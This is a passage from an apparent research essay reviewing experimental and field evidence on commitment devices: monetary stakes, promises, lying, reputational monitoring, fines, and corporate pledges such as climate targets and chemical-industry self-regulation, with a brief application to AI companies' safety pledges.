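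In the earlier example, self-signalling could replace a financial penalty. With a cost of 10, acting today feels like a net loss of 1.6. Suppose that a lapse today would lead to lapses on the next two occasions. The planner gains 2 each time she keeps to the plan, which feels like 1.4 today, or 2.8 for both occasions. That outweighs the 1.6, so she acts with no money at stake. If the cost is 16, she does not want to act on the later occasions either, so linking them to today only makes acting less attractive, and self-signalling fails just as a small fine does.

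Bénabou and Tirole's own model is more gradual. A lapse lowers a person's confidence, and they may forget the lapse. In the model, people with weak willpower resist temptation more often if they start out more confident and if they are more likely to remember giving in.

No study had tested this directly when Bénabou and Tirole wrote, but they describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that comes near it. The researchers first found, for each participant, two sums such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the choice between today and six days again, explaining that it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals, and that participants could choose differently each time. This time, 33 percent switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers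 added that the present choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46 percent switched, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the increase.

The later choices were separate from the first, so they should not have affected it, but participants seem to have treated the first choice as a precedent. An older experiment by Quattrone and Tversky shows that people will act to get good news about themselves even when the action can't change the underlying facts. Participants kept their hands in very cold water for longer if they believed that tolerating it was a sign of a healthy heart, and took them out sooner if they believed it was a sign of a bad one.

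If lapses matter as precedents, excuses matter too. Someone who skips a run has to decide afterwards whether she was weak or the weather was really too bad. If she can tell good reasons from invented ones, she can follow a flexible rule, such as running every day unless she is ill. Otherwise she may need a rule without exceptions, and will then sometimes run when she is ill. Bénabou and Tirole call this kind of rule a "bright line" and argue that people who doubt their willpower and can't check their own excuses may become so afraid of appearing weak to themselves that they turn into misers or workaholics.

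The theory also implies that a small stake might do more lasting good than a large one. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a period of outside control can leave people less able to manage on their own afterwards, since they learn nothing about their willpower from doing what they had to do. By the same reasoning, a runner who finishes with $1,000 at risk will attribute it to the money, while one who finishes with $6 at risk can take some of the credit. Under present bias alone, a larger stake could never make a person less likely to act. The trials described earlier can't settle whether smaller stakes have this advantage.

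### Giving one's word

People often keep promises to strangers even when they would gain by breaking them and nobody could find out. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied this with pairs of participants in California. Player A first decided whether to trust player B. If A refused, each received $5. If A agreed, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or give up $4 to give A a five-in-six chance of receiving $12. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the full $14 or the die roll had been unlucky.

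When no messages were possible, 44 percent of the Bs gave up the $4, compared with 67 percent when B could first send A a written note. In a version that paid each player $7 if A refused, notes from B raised the share from 25 to 49 percent. Across both versions, 79 percent of the Bs who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33 percent of those who did not promise. That gap probably overstates the effect of promising, since people who intend to be generous are more likely to say so, and the overall rise of 23 or 24 points is a better guide. Notes from A to B made no detectable difference.

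Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting other people down. Let τ (tau) be the probability that, in B's opinion, A attaches to B's cooperating. Cooperation is worth $10 to A on average, so a selfish B believes that he is disappointing A by 10τ dollars. If he feels γ (gamma) dollars' worth of guilt for every dollar of disappointment, he cooperates when

14 − 10γτ < 10, or in other words when γτ > 0.4.

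If B thinks that A trusts him completely, he needs to feel only 40 cents of guilt per dollar to cooperate. If he thinks A gives him an even chance of cooperating, he needs to feel 80 cents. On this account, a promise works because B knows it has raised A's expectations. In every version of the experiment, the Bs who cooperated did think that the As expected more of them. But they may simply have assumed that other people could guess what they would do.

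Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play a similar game for euros. Pairs exchanged messages, and most students promised to be generous. The computer then chose one student in each pair to make the decision, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received. The partners did not know whether a switch had occurred, so they had the same grounds for expecting generosity as before.

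Deciders who were still with their original partner kept their promise 73 percent of the time. Others had made a promise but now faced a new partner, who had received a promise from a different student. They were generous only 54 percent of the time, although they believed the new partner expected almost as much of them as an original partner would. When the new partner had received no promise at all, the figure was 52 percent. The students seem to have felt bound by their own promise to a particular person, and hardly at all by a promise someone else had made. This matters wherever one person makes a promise and another has to keep it.

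Money can also outweigh a promise. About half of the students would have given up the €4 anyway, roughly another fifth gave it up because they had promised, and more than a quarter broke their promise and kept the money.

Researchers still disagree about why people keep promises. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2020) argues that experiments of this kind concern informal agreements, not one-sided promises. Dufwenberg is defending his own theory, but the objection is reasonable, since Vanberg's students usually promised each other the same thing. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) identifies three separate motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that does not depend on what the other person expects.

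A later experiment suggests that the word "promise" is not enough by itself. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), B could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. In the original experiment, B wrote the notes in their own words, and some were jokes or poems. Perhaps people feel bound by a promise only if they have put something of themselves into it, or perhaps recipients don't believe a ready-made promise and senders know this.

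### The cost of lying

Many commitments rely on people to report their own failures. A dieter who has bet on her weight may be the only person who sees the reading on the scale. If people lied whenever it benefited them, such a stake would have no effect.

People lie much less than they would if they cared only about money. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined data from 90 studies involving more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. The amount at stake ranged from a few cents to $50 and made almost no difference to how much people lied.

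That last result is surprising, because a fixed dislike of lying should give way once the gain is large enough. It may still give way at sums that experimenters can't afford, and $50 is not life-changing.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out what holds people back from lying. When they raised the chance of a lucky draw from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people with unlucky draws who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. Someone who claims a lucky draw arouses less suspicion when lucky draws are common. People also lied less when the researchers could see the true result. Only two of the many explanations the team compared fitted all the evidence, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest.

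Someone who sincerely promises to quit smoking and later changes his mind has broken a promise without lying. These experiments therefore do more to explain why people admit to failing than why they avoid failing.

### The signature at the top of the form

One popular claim about honesty should no longer be used. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people fill in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The idea was attractive because it cost nothing and it sounded plausible that signing first would draw attention to honesty just before the temptation to lie. Various government agencies adopted the practice.

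Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five of the original authors, retested whether signing at the beginning rather than the end reduces dishonesty in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They found no effect in five experiments with 4,559 participants. They then repeated one of the original experiments with a large sample and a preregistered plan, and again found no effect.

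The 2012 paper also included a field experiment at a car insurance company. Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, reported in *Clusterfake* that this experiment contains fabricated data, though the bloggers do not know for sure who fabricated them. The journal has retracted the paper.

Dan Ariely, one of its authors, also worked on the student deadline experiment from the previous section. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a journal withdrew one of his procrastination studies after critics found signs of data tampering. It is safer to give the deadline experiment no weight.

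The retraction does not undermine Vanberg's results or the other promise experiments, which came from different researchers and measured something else. In those experiments, people made promises to a particular person, usually in their own words. A signature under a printed declaration has neither feature, so its failure fits the poor results of ready-made promises. The retraction is a reason to discard the claim that trivial changes to a pledge's wording or layout can make people keep it.

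### What a small stake depends on

A stake works only if people can tell when someone has broken the commitment. In the present-bias example, a stake of 2.3 was enough because the person was certain to lose it if she failed. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will notice or agree that she failed, she needs a stake of about 9.1. A vague target also makes it easier for her to excuse a lapse to herself, so that the lapse no longer sets a precedent. And it leaves the recipient of a promise unsure what to expect, so on Charness and Dufwenberg's account the person who made the promise feels less guilty about breaking it.

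The loss also has to come soon. If the person in the example lost the stake at once, a stake of 1.6 would be enough instead of 2.3. Longer delays weaken a stake further. Bryan and colleagues describe a study by Thaler in which the median student was indifferent between a prize of $15 today, $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years. If people discount losses in the same way, a $100 penalty three years away deters them no more than a $15 penalty today. Self-signalling needs a short horizon for a different reason, since a lapse can set a precedent only if similar choices will come up again.

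Finally, the person who decides must be the one who feels the loss. Rachel keeps running because she would have to pay the $1,000 herself. If her employer had signed the contract and would pay the penalty, she would have much less reason to keep running. The same is true of promises. Vanberg's deciders largely disregarded what other students had promised. An organisation can lose a great deal by breaking a commitment while the manager who makes the decision loses little, and that manager may not be the person who made the promise.

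## Does the risk of losing face work as well as the risk of losing money?

The risk of losing face can work as well as the risk of losing money, but less reliably. In a large trial in India, people saved about a third more when a fellow villager followed their progress, although they had no money at stake. In Chile, having an observer had no effect beyond that of a text message, and in a British trial, people did worse after a weight-loss service asked them to name an observer. Unlike the size of a lost deposit, the harm from losing face depends on who finds out and what they think of it.

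None of these trials compared people who risked a deposit with people who risked an equal loss of face, partly because nobody knows how to measure loss of face in money. The best evidence comes from studies that vary who is watching the participants.

### A neighbour who knows the balance

Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, worked with about 1,300 people in 60 villages in Karnataka, India. Each person listed their expected income and expenses, set a six-month savings goal and used an ordinary bank or post office account that allowed withdrawals at any time. Every two weeks a surveyor checked the saver's passbook and reminded them of the goal. For a randomly selected group, the surveyor then visited another villager, the "monitor", and showed the monitor the saver's balance and goal.

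Because all the savers received visits and reminders, the comparison isolates the effect of the monitor. In the 30 villages where the researchers assigned monitors at random, monitored savers had 36 percent more in total savings, including other accounts and cash at home, than unmonitored savers. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 76 percent. Monitoring raised the share of savers who reached their goal from about 7 to 14 percent, so most people missed it even with a neighbour watching. Fifteen months after the monitoring stopped, the difference in savings was about as large but could have been due to chance.

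The monitors earned up to 200 rupees (about $4) if their saver succeeded, so they had a reason to nag. They earned the first 50 rupees when the saver reached half the goal. If nagging explained the result, many monitored savers should have finished just above that mark, but they did not. Breza and Chandrasekhar conclude that the payments mattered little, though they acknowledge that only a trial without payments could confirm it.

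Some monitors worked much better than others. Savings were about 17 percent higher when the monitor was better connected in the village by one standard deviation, a typical difference between two villagers. They were about 20 percent higher when the monitor was a friend of the saver's friend instead of one step further away. The researchers explain this with a simple model, in which a person saves if

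*q* × [*y*(1) − *y*(0)] > *c*.

Here *c* is the effort of saving, *y*(1) is how well someone thinks of a person who saved, and *y*(0) is how well they think of one who didn't. *q* is the number of people the saver will deal with later who will have heard whether she saved. The left-hand side is her reputational stake. Suppose each person's good opinion is worth 20 rupees to her in future favours, and saving takes effort worth 100 rupees. She has too little reason to save if a monitor tells two of the people she deals with, but enough if the monitor tells ten.

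Sixty-three percent of monitors told others about the saver's progress, and 40 percent of monitored savers heard that their monitor had done so. More than a year later, randomly chosen villagers were more likely to hold an opinion of the saver that matched the saver's actual progress if the monitor was well connected. The researchers also described the experiment to 128 people in other villages and asked whom they would hire. Most preferred the better saver as a supervisor or a collector of village funds, but cared less when the job was manual labor. A bad reputation could therefore cost a villager income, which again makes it hard to separate soft commitments from hard ones.

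In the other 30 villages, savers chose their own monitors. They reached their goals more often than their unmonitored neighbours, by about 6 percentage points, but saved no more overall. Self-chosen monitors may still have helped, because the unmonitored people in these villages saved unusually large amounts. Choosing monitors may have started conversations about saving that influenced everyone. But there is reason for caution about letting people choose. In the model, a person who expects to succeed gains from a monitor with many friends, while a person who expects to fail would prefer one who tells nobody.

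### Savings groups and text messages in Chile

*Saving more in groups* (Kast, Meier and Pomeranz, 2018) compared a social incentive with a financial one. The 2,687 participants ran tiny businesses in Chile, such as street stalls, and already met regularly in groups to repay small loans. The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three offers. The first was a basic savings account paying 0.3 percent interest after inflation, and the second was an account paying 5 percent. The third was the basic account with the option of announcing a weekly deposit goal to the group. At later meetings the group checked members' deposit slips, and those who had met their goal earned a sticker and eventually a diploma.

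Members of the savings groups made 3.7 times as many deposits over the year as people who received only the basic account, and their average balance was almost twice as high. The higher interest rate barely changed the number of deposits. It also had little effect on most people's balances, though a few large savers make that comparison less certain. Despite the groups' higher averages, more than half of the members who opened an account never added to the minimum opening deposit.

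The savings groups were compared with a very small reward, and nobody stood to lose anything, so the result doesn't show that reputation beats money. The average balance in the basic account was about 4,400 pesos, or $9, on which the higher interest rate would have earned an extra 40 cents a year. The extra saving was also not clearly good for the participants, because they were borrowing at about 90 percent a year and might have done better to repay their loans.

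A year later, Kast and colleagues tried to find out why the groups had worked. They asked 871 of the account holders to set a new weekly goal and divided them at random into three sets. One set received a weekly text message about whether they had made their deposit, and a "Savings Buddy" of their choice received the same news. Another set had no buddy but received the same message, along with the share of similar people who had made a deposit that week. The third received no messages. The messages increased saving by about as much as the groups had, but adding a buddy did not make them more effective.

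The researchers suggest that the savings groups may have worked mainly by reminding people of their goals. That can't explain the Indian result, because the unmonitored savers there received reminders too. One difference is that the Chilean savers picked their own buddies. People may pick someone who will think well of them even if they don't make a deposit, so they would have little to lose. The second set also learned how other people were doing, which may have motivated them as much as a buddy would have.

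Reminders do not always help, though. In *When the message hurts*, Andrieş and Walker (2022) sent savers in Romania either general reminders or information about other people's savings goals. Neither increased saving, and both discouraged people who had set a goal, especially a high one. Among people who received no messages, those who set goals saved more. The researchers suspect that the messages drew attention to unrealistic goals. A monitor could have the same effect on someone who has already fallen far behind.

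### Asking a friend to check

Savani's two weight-loss trials tested different reputational stakes. In *The Effects of a Commitment Device on Health Outcomes*, Savani (2018) recruited 364 paying users of a British online weight-loss service. She asked 118 to name a "coach", a friend or relative she could contact after four weeks to check their progress. She offered another 101 a refund of one month's fee, about £5 on average, and left the rest to carry on as usual.

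Of the people asked to name a coach, 41 percent did. Among those who refused and gave a reason, 30 percent did not want to share the coach's contact details and 29 percent did not want to tell anyone about their goal. After 12 weeks, the people asked to name a coach had lost 1.1 percent of their starting weight, while the comparison group had lost 2.2 percent. After adjusting for other differences, Savani estimated that the request left people 1.5 kilograms heavier than they would otherwise have been.

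This result deserves some skepticism because participants reported their own weight, 55 percent reported none near the 12-week mark, and the main estimate rests on 104 people. The coaches were also less involved than intended. Only a little over half said they had taken an active part, and three did not know that anyone had named them. Weak coaching might explain why the coaches didn't help, but not why people did worse. Savani tentatively attributes this to the commitment overload mentioned earlier, since one more obligation may have discouraged people who already found their goal hard.

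The refund made no detectable difference. But this wasn't a test of a monetary stake, because users paid the fee whether or not they lost weight.

*Can commitment contracts boost participation in public health programmes?* reports Savani's other trial, which involved 197 people on a free 11-week weight-loss course in London. About half signed a card printed as a contract with themselves and took it home. With nobody watching, their only stake was their self-respect. Seventy-seven percent of them completed the course, compared with 69 percent of the others. A gap of 8 points could easily arise by chance among so few people, though it became statistically significant once Savani adjusted for age, tutor and other factors. Average weight loss was nearly the same in both groups, at 2.8 and 2.6 percent.

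The contract seemed to help mainly those who had missed the introductory class, where tutors got to know people and urged them to stick with the course. Among people who missed the class, those with a contract went to 71 percent of their sessions, compared with just over half for those without one. Among people who attended it, a contract made little difference, and those without one went to 75 percent. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that a second soft commitment may add little to the first.

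### Wanting others to see the commitment

Reputation can also affect whether people make a commitment at all. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (Exley and Naecker, 2017) reports a field experiment in which people could agree to give up money if they failed to follow through with an action. Significantly more people agreed when their choice was public. Exley and Naecker propose that people accept such contracts partly to impress others, and not only because they know they have a self-control problem.

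Someone who signs up to look determined gets part of the benefit before doing anything difficult. She may still follow through, since both her money and her reputation are now at risk. But high take-up of a public pledge is poor evidence that people need it or expect to keep it.

### What a reputational stake needs

**The observer matters.** The Indian savers responded most to monitors who could spread the news or who moved in the same circles. Savani cites a study by Nyer and Dellande (2010) in which people lost more weight after a gym displayed their pledges on a noticeboard, with the largest effect on those most sensitive to others' opinions. Breza and Chandrasekhar expect monitors to have less effect in cities, where people can turn to markets or other contacts if their neighbours think badly of them.

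People risk losing face only if the observer can recognise a breach. In the Indian villages, the goal was a number, and surveyors copied the balance from an officially stamped passbook. The Chilean groups checked deposit slips. By contrast, almost half of the coaches who said they had been active in Savani's online trial were not sure whether the person they coached had reached the target. Even a visible measure can leave a loophole. The Chilean groups saw members' deposits but not their withdrawals, so members could have paid money in before a meeting and taken it out afterwards. Most evidently did not, because balances rose along with deposits.

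The risk of losing face is weaker when people have a ready excuse for failing, because the failure then reveals less about them. Suppose a monitor thinks a saver is as likely to be responsible as not. If responsible people miss their savings goals 20 percent of the time and irresponsible people 80 percent, a missed goal lowers the monitor's estimate that the saver is responsible from 50 to 20 percent. If a bad harvest raises those rates to 70 and 90 percent, a missed goal lowers the estimate only to 44 percent, so most of the reputational stake is gone.

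People also seek out excuses. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between a larger payment for themselves and a fairer split with a stranger. Most chose the fair split when they knew how their choice would affect the stranger. When they could avoid finding out, many did, and took the larger payment. The experiment was small and anonymous, but it suggests that a vague pledge may appeal to people because it leaves room for an excuse later.

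A deposit contract also needs a recognisable breach and someone to rule on it. But the person loses the same amount whether or not the referee respects them, and in the smoking trials, a good reason for relapsing did not reduce the loss.

### When a fine becomes a price

Combining both kinds of stake, by adding a small fine to a duty that people already feel, can backfire. For *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. At first, parents who came late kept a teacher waiting but paid nothing for it. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, while it changed little at the four centres without a fine.

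One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting and now felt that they were paying for her time. Let *g* be the guilt a parent feels without a fine, *g*′ the guilt that remains once there is a fine, and *f* the fine, all in shekels. The fine makes lateness more costly only if

*f* + *g*′ > *g*, or in other words if *f* > *g* − *g*′.

If guilt falls from the equivalent of 25 shekels to 5 when a fine of 10 is introduced, the total penalty for being late falls from 25 to 15. A parent who values the extra time at 20 used to arrive on time but now comes late. A fine of 40 would raise the total to 45 and keep her punctual, even though she feels less guilty. So the study gives reason to be wary of small fines, but it did not test large ones.

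The centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late as often as before, at least for the four weeks that remained in the study. Their guilt apparently did not recover. If it had stayed equivalent to a 5-shekel fine, lateness should have risen further when the 10-shekel fine ended. It did not, which suggests that the fine had been deterring hardly anyone.

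Another explanation does not involve guilt. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they were late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss both explanations, but their data don't show which is right. Under either explanation, a legislature that sets a trivial fine for breaking a safety pledge may make the breach look more acceptable.

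Their companion paper, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), reports similar results for rewards. Students who received a fixed fee for taking a 50-question test answered about 28 questions correctly. Those who also received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23 right, and those who received one shekel per correct answer got about 35. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1 percent of the total, out of the researchers' funds, collected 154, and pairs promised 10 percent collected 219.

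Later studies suggest that this is not a general rule. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers who received no payment for performance averaged 1,521 points, while those paid one cent for every 1,000 points averaged 1,883. This is strong evidence that very low pay is not always worse than none. It has less bearing on the teenagers or the parents, though, because pressing keys is a dull task that nobody feels morally bound to do well.

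Blood donation is a better test because donors have a moral motive. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, reviewed field studies of 19 incentives and found that 18 increased donations. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and concluded that incentives sometimes weaken moral motives and sometimes strengthen them, depending partly on what people take the incentive to mean. The day-care result is best read as an example of what can happen, and the size of the effect in ten centres in one city is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

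### When each kind of stake is stronger

Money is the better stake for behavior that other people can't see or don't care about. It also suits people who could easily leave the community that would think less of them for failing. The amount is known in advance, so people can try to choose one large enough to keep them to their plans. Its main weakness is low take-up. Only 11 to 14 percent of smokers accepted a deposit contract in the two large trials described earlier, whereas 41 percent of Savani's online dieters named a coach. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but people don't need spare cash to stake their reputation.

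The risk of losing face is likely to work better than the risk of losing money where people will deal with each other for years and hear about broken promises. Someone who puts down a deposit can lose only that amount, but a bad reputation can lose her a job, a loan and her neighbours' help. Because that loss has no fixed limit, she cannot easily judge in advance how much she is risking. The loss may be trivial if nobody is paying attention, and people who expect to fail have a reason to choose an inattentive audience.

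The risks of losing face and losing money can reinforce each other. In an earlier experiment that Breza and Chandrasekhar describe, Indian villagers played an investment game in which one player had to trust another with money. Pairs did better when a well-connected villager was watching, and the observer's connections mattered even more when the observer could also fine the player who received the money. This fine probably conveyed disapproval because it came from a person whose opinion already counted, whereas the day-care centres' fine went to the business that the parents had inconvenienced and was easy to mistake for a charge.

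Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) tested this distinction and found that a fine deters people more effectively when it is framed as retribution and collected publicly. This difference in framing may also explain why the smokers' deposits did not become a price for smoking. The smokers had agreed to the penalty in advance as part of an effort to quit, and in the Philippines the money they lost went to charity, so they were unlikely to see it as a fee for permission to smoke.

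## Do commitments work on companies as they do on people?

Commitments only partly work on companies the way they do on people. A company that deceives its customers or investors can lose far more in reputation than it pays in fines. But when the harm falls on outsiders, studies of share prices find little sign of a reputational penalty. Companies have also dropped public environmental targets with hardly anyone noticing. Voluntary pledges seem to need someone who can check them and punish a breach.

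### Who inside the company pays

The manager who decides to break a company's pledge may bear little of the loss. Suppose that breaking a pledge would earn a company $60 million but cost it $100 million in lost trust. The owners would be $40 million worse off, so they should want to keep the pledge. A manager who holds 0.1 percent of the shares would bear only $40,000 of that loss. If breaking the pledge lets her launch a product on time and collect a $200,000 bonus, she comes out $160,000 ahead.

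The evidence is mixed on how much directors suffer when investors sue their firm for fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) cites two studies that found little evidence of harm to directors' reputations. A third study concluded that outside directors of sued firms lose seats on other companies' boards.

Leaders can also leave, and a new chief executive may feel little obligation to keep a predecessor's pledge, as Vanberg's students did with promises made by other students. The company keeps its reputation when a leader leaves, so its owners still have something to lose. But a manager who expects to leave before a penalty arrives has little reason to care about it.

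A pledge might work better on a company than on a person in one respect, because it can help settle disputes inside the company. Suppose the safety team wants another month of testing and the sales team wants to launch. Without a public pledge, the two teams have to argue about testing for every product, and the sales team can always point to the revenue. If the company has publicly promised the tests, the sales team has to explain why the company should break its word. The promise could settle the dispute even if the outside penalty for breaking it would be small. None of the trials described so far tested this, and it would work only if the safety team had enough standing for others to listen to it. Employees also have a stake in the pledge, since some may have joined because of it and may leave if the company drops it.

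### What investors charge for misconduct

Economists estimate a company's reputational loss from its share price. When news of misconduct breaks, the price falls by roughly what investors expect the misconduct to cost the company. Economists subtract the expected fines and settlements and treat the rest as lost reputation, meaning the future earnings that investors expect the company to lose because customers buy less or because suppliers and lenders demand better terms.

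Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. These companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value as the news came out. About a quarter of the loss only corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. Legal penalties explained another 9 percent, and the researchers attributed the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation.

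The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The loss was larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, the unwritten understandings that make people willing to do business with a firm.

These multiples are less exact than they look. The researchers counted whatever loss remained after subtracting other costs as reputational, so it includes any cost they overlooked. The sample also includes only companies that the authorities caught. de Batz and Kočenda (2024) combined 111 studies of how markets react to news of financial crime, and found that publication bias had inflated the reported fall in share prices more than threefold. Their correction is for the literature as a whole and can't simply be applied to one study, but it is a reason to distrust precise figures.

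### Customers, investors and everyone else

Companies that break environmental laws also lose market value, but *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that the loss is only about as large as the legal penalties. According to Mirova's summary of the paper, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, they attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero.

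In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis and reached the same result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty. The average legal penalty had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, so even the part of the stake that had some effect had become a weaker deterrent.

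The usual explanation is that people punish a company when they have reason to worry about their own dealings with it. An investor who relied on false accounts will doubt the next set, but someone who buys paint from a company that polluted a distant river still gets the same paint. However, fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so comparing them is a weak test of this explanation.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, came closer by comparing different kinds of wrongdoing under the same British regulators. At the time, these regulators normally announced a case only once it was over, together with the fine, so investors received all the news at once. After excluding cases in which news had leaked or other events could have moved the share price, they had 40 left, from 2001 to 2011.

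Share prices fell an average of 1.68 percent over the three days around the announcement. In the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, for example through mis-sold financial products, the fall was 2.62 percent. In the 14 cases that harmed third parties, for example through weak checks on money laundering, prices rose 0.24 percent, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

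Fourteen cases is a small sample, and Armour and colleagues point out that investors may have reacted well to the third-party cases out of relief that the regulator had not found something worse. Still, the results fit the earlier pattern, and they come from another country and a cleaner method. A column about the study on VoxEU, where economists present their research, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harming third parties, since the market adds none.

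The British cases also show that a small fine can trigger a large loss. The median payment, including compensation, was only 0.01 percent of the company's market value, but the average reputational loss was nearly nine times the average payment. The size of that loss was unrelated to the size of the fine. Investors seem to have reacted to what they learned about the company from an enforcer they trusted.

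If someone used an AI model to cause an epidemic or a large cyberattack, most victims would have no business relationship with the company that built it. On this evidence, investors might penalize the company little for taking that risk, beyond what they expected courts and regulators to make it pay. A company that falsely told customers or shareholders it was keeping a safety pledge would more closely resemble the firms that falsified their accounts. However, all three studies concern alleged or proven violations of binding rules. A company can abandon a voluntary promise without breaking any rule, and often no authority announces that it has done so.

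### Targets that vanish

Corporate climate targets are a closer match for a voluntary safety pledge. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies whose targets for reducing carbon emissions ended in 2020. Eighty-eight companies (9 percent) missed their targets. The targets of another 320 (31 percent) disappeared, so outsiders never learned the outcome. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the 2020 target of Finnair, the Finnish airline, was missing from that year's financial statements. Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

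Only three of the 88 failures received any media coverage. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in the failing companies' share prices, the tone of their media coverage, their environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from their shareholders. The companies had already benefited, because media coverage and environmental scores improved significantly when companies first announced the targets.

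A company in this position gains by announcing an ambitious target whether or not it expects to meet it, like a person who commits in public to look determined. In Breza and Chandrasekhar's terms, the company had almost no reputation at stake, however much people cared about the climate, because hardly anyone who mattered to it heard whether it had succeeded.

Investors may also have failed to react because they expected the failures or thought the targets unimportant, and a sample of 88 companies could hide a small effect. But investors' ignorance of the failures was probably a large part of the reason. According to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the research published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, journalists were more likely to report an outcome that the company had disclosed than to discover it independently. A company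 that misses its target therefore has good reason to keep quiet. Researchers who studied 345 cases of misconduct by European firms similarly write on a London School of Economics blog that companies under scrutiny disclose as little as they can, which leaves investors dependent on the media.

More than 600 of the companies neither missed their target nor let it disappear. But nobody knows how many of them would have cut their emissions by as much without a target, and a low target is easy to meet.

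### The chemical industry's promise

Researchers have tested the effect of another voluntary program, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

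All members of the association had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. An association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

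King and Lenox compared each plant's toxic emissions with the typical emissions of plants of the same size in the same line of business. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the program. This is consistent with some companies joining to use the program's good name to hide a poor record. However, large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

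Members then reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to real progress. But the pace had picked up only among companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

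Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this evidence inconclusive. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may be the ones that join, hoping to learn from others. The program could then help them and still look useless. To avoid this problem, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner after Dow joins, the program is probably the reason.

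They applied this reasoning to data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution per employee that they could attribute to the program. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to that of comparable plants. The method assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. That assumption is debatable, though the researchers ran statistical checks on it. Their results apply only to the program's early form, because it did not require outside certification until 2002.

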